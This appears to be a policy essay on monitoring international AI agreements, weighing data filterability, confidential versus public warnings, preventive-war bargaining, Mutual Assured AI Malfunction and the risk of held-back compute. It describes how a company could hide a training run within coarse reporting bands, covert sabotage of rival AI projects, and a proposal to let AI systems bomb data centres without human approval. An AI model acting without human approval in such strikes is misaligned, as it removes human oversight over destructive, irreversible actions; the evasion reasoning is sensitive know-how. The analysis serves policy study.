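Daley argues that monitoring should have "filterability", meaning that the system itself separates the answer about compliance from everything else, instead of relying on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The inspected party must also be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined state.

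Daley also doubts that any filter will stay effective. The analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the owner handed it over. A company that reports every two weeks how it divides its compute publishes 26 sets of figures a year. An analyst could compare them with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, and perhaps work out when the company trains its models and when the next one will be ready. A rival can also store the figures and study them in five years with much better AI. A company or government deciding what to reveal therefore has to guess what future systems will be able to infer.

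There are several ways to make the data less revealing, but they also weaken the warning. Suppose a company with 200,000 H100s reports only which 20-point band its research share falls into, such as 40% to 60%. It could then move almost 20% of its chips, or 40,000, without changing its report:

29 days × 100,000 ÷ 40,000 = about 72 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP

Publishing the figures three months late would keep the company's launch dates secret, but the 29-day run would end long before the figures came out. Deleting old data would prevent future analysts from studying it, but a monitor needs that data as a baseline.

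A better compromise is to keep the exact figures on a computer that both sides trust and release only a signal that an agreed trigger has been met. The computer could report, for instance, that the share of compute serving customers had fallen by 20 percentage points since the last period or over the past year. The monitor would then automatically request clarification without seeing the figures. Such a computer would be much simpler to build than a data centre for testing whole models, so it could serve as a trial of the idea.

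Domestic politics may still undermine the arrangement. As Daley notes, opponents of an agreement can point to any remaining doubt and demand more access. Each increase in access then gives opponents on the other side a new reason to complain about spying.

### Public and confidential warnings

The monitoring body also needs to protect its own sources, such as an engineer who reported a hidden project, and its methods, such as how small a site its analysts can recognise.

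If a monitoring body publishes a warning with its evidence, outside experts can look for mistakes and governments will find it hard to claim they never heard about the problem. But the site's owner also learns which clue revealed the site and can hide that clue next time. According to Coe and Vaynman, evidence of one state's cheating can also weaken other states' reasons to comply. A mistaken public warning would harm an innocent company, and most first leads in a wide search are false.

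A confidential warning avoids most of this harm, but the governments that receive it may ignore it, disagree in private or keep it from other countries at risk. Errors are also more likely to go uncorrected, because fewer people can challenge them. Before the Iraq war, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, mainly because they presumed that a country so good at hiding things would leave little evidence. Wider scrutiny might have exposed how weak that reasoning was, though possibly too late.

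The body could combine the two approaches by warning all member governments confidentially and at the same time, then publishing a short notice after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. In the notice, the body would state what it suspects, how confident it is and how the owner has replied. Because the publication date is set in advance, no government could suppress the warning by delaying its answer. The body should publish earlier if the members agree, since a short training run could finish within 30 days.

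When a secret tip leads the monitoring body to a new building, the body can often publish a commercial satellite image, permits and utility records instead of the tip. Anyone could check this evidence, and the source would remain hidden.

Redirected chips leave no such public trace, and the only evidence may be a confidential log or one employee's word. A small panel of experts from several countries could examine the evidence in private and publish only whether they find it convincing. Baker and colleagues likewise want whistleblowers to report through non-public channels. But if only a dozen people know about a training run, the company can infer even from a notice that names no source that one of them has probably talked. The body would have to find a second source before publishing, or accept that the employee might lose their job because of the warning.

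## Whether warning prevents a decisive jump or provokes one

Once a monitoring body sends its warning, the outcome depends on the governments that receive it. They may use the time to prepare, or they may attack the site before the builder finishes.

In the argument that warning keeps the peace, a government that expects to hear of any buildup need not assume the worst when it hears nothing, and a builder that expects others to find out gains less from secrecy. Neither has to act out of fear of surprise, so both can wait.

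### When silence is reassuring

Hearing nothing is reassuring only if the monitor would probably have noticed a buildup. To take invented numbers, suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is secretly gathering compute, and the monitor catches 90% of such projects in time. If no warning comes, the chance falls to:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

In Gan's model, a monitor just good enough to deter cheating had only a 32% chance of finding it in time. If that monitor found nothing, a government that had put the chance of cheating at 20% would lower its estimate only to about 15%, so it would have almost as much reason to worry as before.

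A body that monitors only chips also cannot reassure anyone about algorithms. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much as chips and data centres. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials as well as the markets in January 2025.

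The claim about secrecy holds for slow buildups, such as the 21-month project in the earlier illustration. But the three-month run on redirected chips would end before the monitor noticed it, so secrecy would keep its full value. A builder that expects detection may also hurry, or choose methods that the monitor has trouble detecting.

The argument that early warning prevents a decisive jump is weakest where it assumes that a government can safely wait for the warning. Waiting is safe only if the government could still respond effectively once warned, and better detection does not give it the means to respond.

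### Conditions for a bargain

According to Daley, three conditions must hold for two rivals to both want to warn each other: both expect to keep developing AI, neither believes that a small, temporary lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and the cost of an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise exceeds the benefit of concealment.

An example shows why the size of the prize matters. Suppose one country will surprise the other unless they agree to exchange warnings. The surprise gains its author 20 and costs the victim 30, because the victim has to mobilise in a hurry. A country that thinks it has a chance *f* of being the one ahead will sign if:

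(1 − f) × 30 > f × 20, so f < 60%

Both countries sign as long as each has between a 40% and a 60% chance of leading. If a lead lasts for decades, so that the country that springs the surprise gains 100 and the other loses 110, the range shrinks to between 48% and 52%. Any country that is clearly ahead then refuses, because almost everything a warning gives one side comes at the other's expense.

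Today's leader may therefore be the hardest country to recruit. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that China is unlikely to accept such an invasive agreement to avoid falling behind, since it trails the United States by perhaps eight months and leads in batteries, robots and much else. One of the plan's authors replied that the side falling behind will generally want a deal more, so the United States would become keener if China caught up. That is reasonable, but a deal requires both countries to want it at the same time.

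*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* suggests that the leading country should move first. If the United States slowed its own AI development and offered China a reciprocal audit, China would have strong incentives to agree. This might work if American leaders feared losing control of AI more than they valued their lead. A leading country that expected its advantage to last would have no reason to make the offer.

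### Why a credible warning can lead to an attack

In the bargaining theory of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, both sides would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. They may fight anyway if one side is about to become much stronger, because that side cannot credibly promise to honour today's bargain once it has the power to demand a better one.

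Suppose two equally strong countries divide something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A peaceful split gives each 50, while a war now gives each an average of 50 − 10 = 40, so neither starts one. Then one country, the leader, begins a buildup that might produce a decisive jump, after which the other, the follower, would get only 10. The follower does better by attacking first if:

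chance of the jump × share it would lose > cost of attacking

chance × 40 > 10, so chance > 25%

If the follower puts the chance of a decisive jump at 10%, it waits. A credible report that raises its estimate to 60% makes an attack the better choice, even though only the follower's information has changed. The leader would promise the follower a share of 45, which both prefer to war, but nothing would hold the leader to that promise after the jump. An earlier warning gives the follower more time both to negotiate and to plan a strike.

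The follower is more tempted to attack when it would lose little by doing so. If it could stop the buildup with a cyberattack while losing only 2, it would attack at any chance above 5%. The attack would do much less damage than a war, at least until the leader retaliated.

Governments don't decide on war with a formula, and the numbers are invented. But the formula shows that governments can prevent an attack by making the jump less likely, making an attack more damaging for the follower, or reducing what the follower would lose from the jump.

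### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the temptation to attack a rival's AI project could become a source of stability. They expect major powers to try to stop any rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every task, and using it to dominate everyone else. Rivals would threaten to disable the project, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from a dash for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They say it may arise anyway and that states should make it safer, but deny that they are advocating attacks.

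The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM the sabotage comes before the rival has finished its project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. States would tell each other in advance which developments would provoke which response. The clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own.

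All of this requires states to see what their rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such a regime is stable only if each side has enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, and notes that states could increase both. A compute monitor could supply some of the visibility, but a recursion is among the hardest things to detect, because AI agents doing research can look much like a customer service from outside.

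Arnold's critique appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold fears that a state will sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A state might also attack first because it expects to be attacked by a rival that thinks the state is close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for transparency would help. They are right that the danger already exists, but a state that has publicly said which signs would lead it to sabotage a project is under more pressure to act when it thinks it sees one, even if it is mistaken.

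Another objection concerns incentives. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, argue that stopping voluntarily costs a state essentially the same as being sabotaged, since it loses its programme either way. In simple terms, a state will try if:

chance of success × gain > chance of sabotage × loss beyond what stopping would have cost

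If trying and failing leaves a builder no worse off than not trying, even a 1% chance of success makes trying worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is still useful, because the builder has to spend heavily on protection, which slows its research and reveals its intentions. The builder would also lose whatever it had spent before the sabotage. These drawbacks may discourage a half-hearted attempt but are unlikely to stop a government that thinks its survival depends on winning.

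*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, warns that better security at AI projects could make covert sabotage infeasible and leave a missile strike as the only threat, which it calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree not to harden their projects in this way. That would be a difficult commitment, because the same security keeps out thieves, and the report on the Hugging Face attack in July has given companies new reasons to isolate their systems.

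Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from David Abecassis that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They reply that it would take months to years in most projections. Even so, a recursion lasting two months would finish before the well-prepared chain in the earlier illustration, which took 2.75 months from first sign to response.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford argues against the whole analogy with nuclear deterrence. He and Oscar Delaney also question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could quickly make such a gap enormous. The dispute remains open because nobody has observed a full recursion, but what governments believe about it matters more for preventing war than who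 is right.

### Compute held back under an agreement

An agreement that restrains AI development can create a danger if it collapses. The AI Futures Project's plan would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while the world keeps building compute. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the unused potential to dry tinder, because any country that left the agreement could immediately redirect its chips to the forbidden research.

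His estimate uses the plan's own figures. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion (rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) about five times faster:

2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, so a year of progress takes about 15 days

2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, so a year of progress takes about 14 hours

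These speeds are probably too high. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to give a result, more chips won't produce it on the first day. But even if the true speed-up were a fifth of Davidson's 2033 figure, a year's progress would take about ten weeks, which is less time than the best-prepared chain of responses would take.

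Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. Each country's chips would also need regular coded permission from the other to keep running. If one country cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's compute.

Davidson doubts that the victim would attack the cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing and losing both countries' data centres, because the United States would strike back. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could soon rebuild. And China would end up further behind the United States. In the plan's 2040 figures, it has more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the protected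 reserves that would survive. The American developers might also have copied their new model elsewhere before the attack.

The LessWrong critique adds that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. A panel of experts might argue for weeks over whether a training method is dangerous, whereas radar shows clearly when a country has launched missiles. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than none. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the AI Futures Project itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years.

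One of Davidson's suggested fixes is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a single error in the monitoring data could then trigger strikes that destroy much of two economies.

His main remedy is to limit compute itself. Governments would ban new chip factories and data centres, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, there would be much less compute to redirect. Governments could also change their minds more easily, since they can build more data centres later but would be very reluctant to demolish existing ones. The ban would also help a monitor, because any new large data centre would be a clear danger signal, like the unlicensed uranium mine of 1946.

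The drawback is that software can leak, and a hidden project can copy a new method much more easily than it can obtain a million chips. Davidson also accepts that large models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones that reason in a form people cannot follow. He leans towards limiting compute first but is unsure which approach is safer.

An agreement that only provides early warning leaves companies free to use their chips for research, so if it collapsed, they would have much less compute to suddenly move into research. In Gan's model, a company that moved all its customers' compute into capability research would speed up its progress by a little under 40%, compared with Davidson's factor of 25. The two models make different assumptions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the collapse of a warning agreement would be far less dangerous than that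 of a long pause.

### Three warnings

The formula for preventive attack can show how a warning's effect depends on the available response. In each case below, the follower attacks if its expected loss from waiting exceeds 10, the loss from a war. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Follower's estimate of the chance of a jump | Share it would lose | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
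| True warning, agreed response | 90% | 8 | 7.2 | Wait |
| True warning, no response | 90% | 40 | 36 | Attack |
| False warning in a crisis, no time to check | 50% | 40 | 20 | Attack |
| False warning in a crisis, inspection finds nothing | 10% | 40 | 4 | Wait |

**A true warning with an agreed response.** The monitor reports that the leader has secretly moved 100,000 chips to a training run. Under a response the two countries have already agreed on, inspectors enter the site within days, and the follower may move an equal amount of its own compute into research. Daley suggests other graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. The follower still expects to fall slightly behind, but it would lose a share of only 8, so it has no reason to start a war.

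The follower has to declare its own buildup. Otherwise the leader's monitors will detect a sudden buildup, and each side may keep responding to the other with more. The follower also needs chips that are already installed, because new ones would arrive long after the leader's training run had ended.

Even a true warning backed by good evidence makes war more likely if the follower has few chips and no agreement to invoke. Its only options are then to accept the jump or attack. Without the warning, it might have put the chance of a jump at 10% and waited. The follower may still prefer war to domination by a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

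A country in that position can still prepare to lose less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and proposes resilience to reduce it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, together with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war. For example, a country might protect its power grid and military communications against AI-assisted attacks. If that cut its expected loss from 40 to 8, waiting would be the better choice even if the jump were certain. No one knows whether any defence would hold against superintelligence, but a country can start building these defences without its rival's consent.

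**A false warning in a crisis.** Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of real buildups and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In quiet times, the follower might put the chance of a real buildup at 2% before the warning and about 16% after it, below the 25% at which an attack becomes worthwhile. During a military stand-off, it might start at 10%, and the same false warning would raise its estimate to 50%.

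If a second, independent check with the same error rates found nothing, the estimate would fall back to 10%. With access rights already in place, inspectors could finish this check in under ten days, and a direct line between the two governments might clear up the mistake even sooner. If the follower can't wait that long, the most important thing is whether its response can be reversed. Moving chips from customers to research would cost it some revenue but could be undone when the cloud service opened, unlike a missile strike on the data centre.
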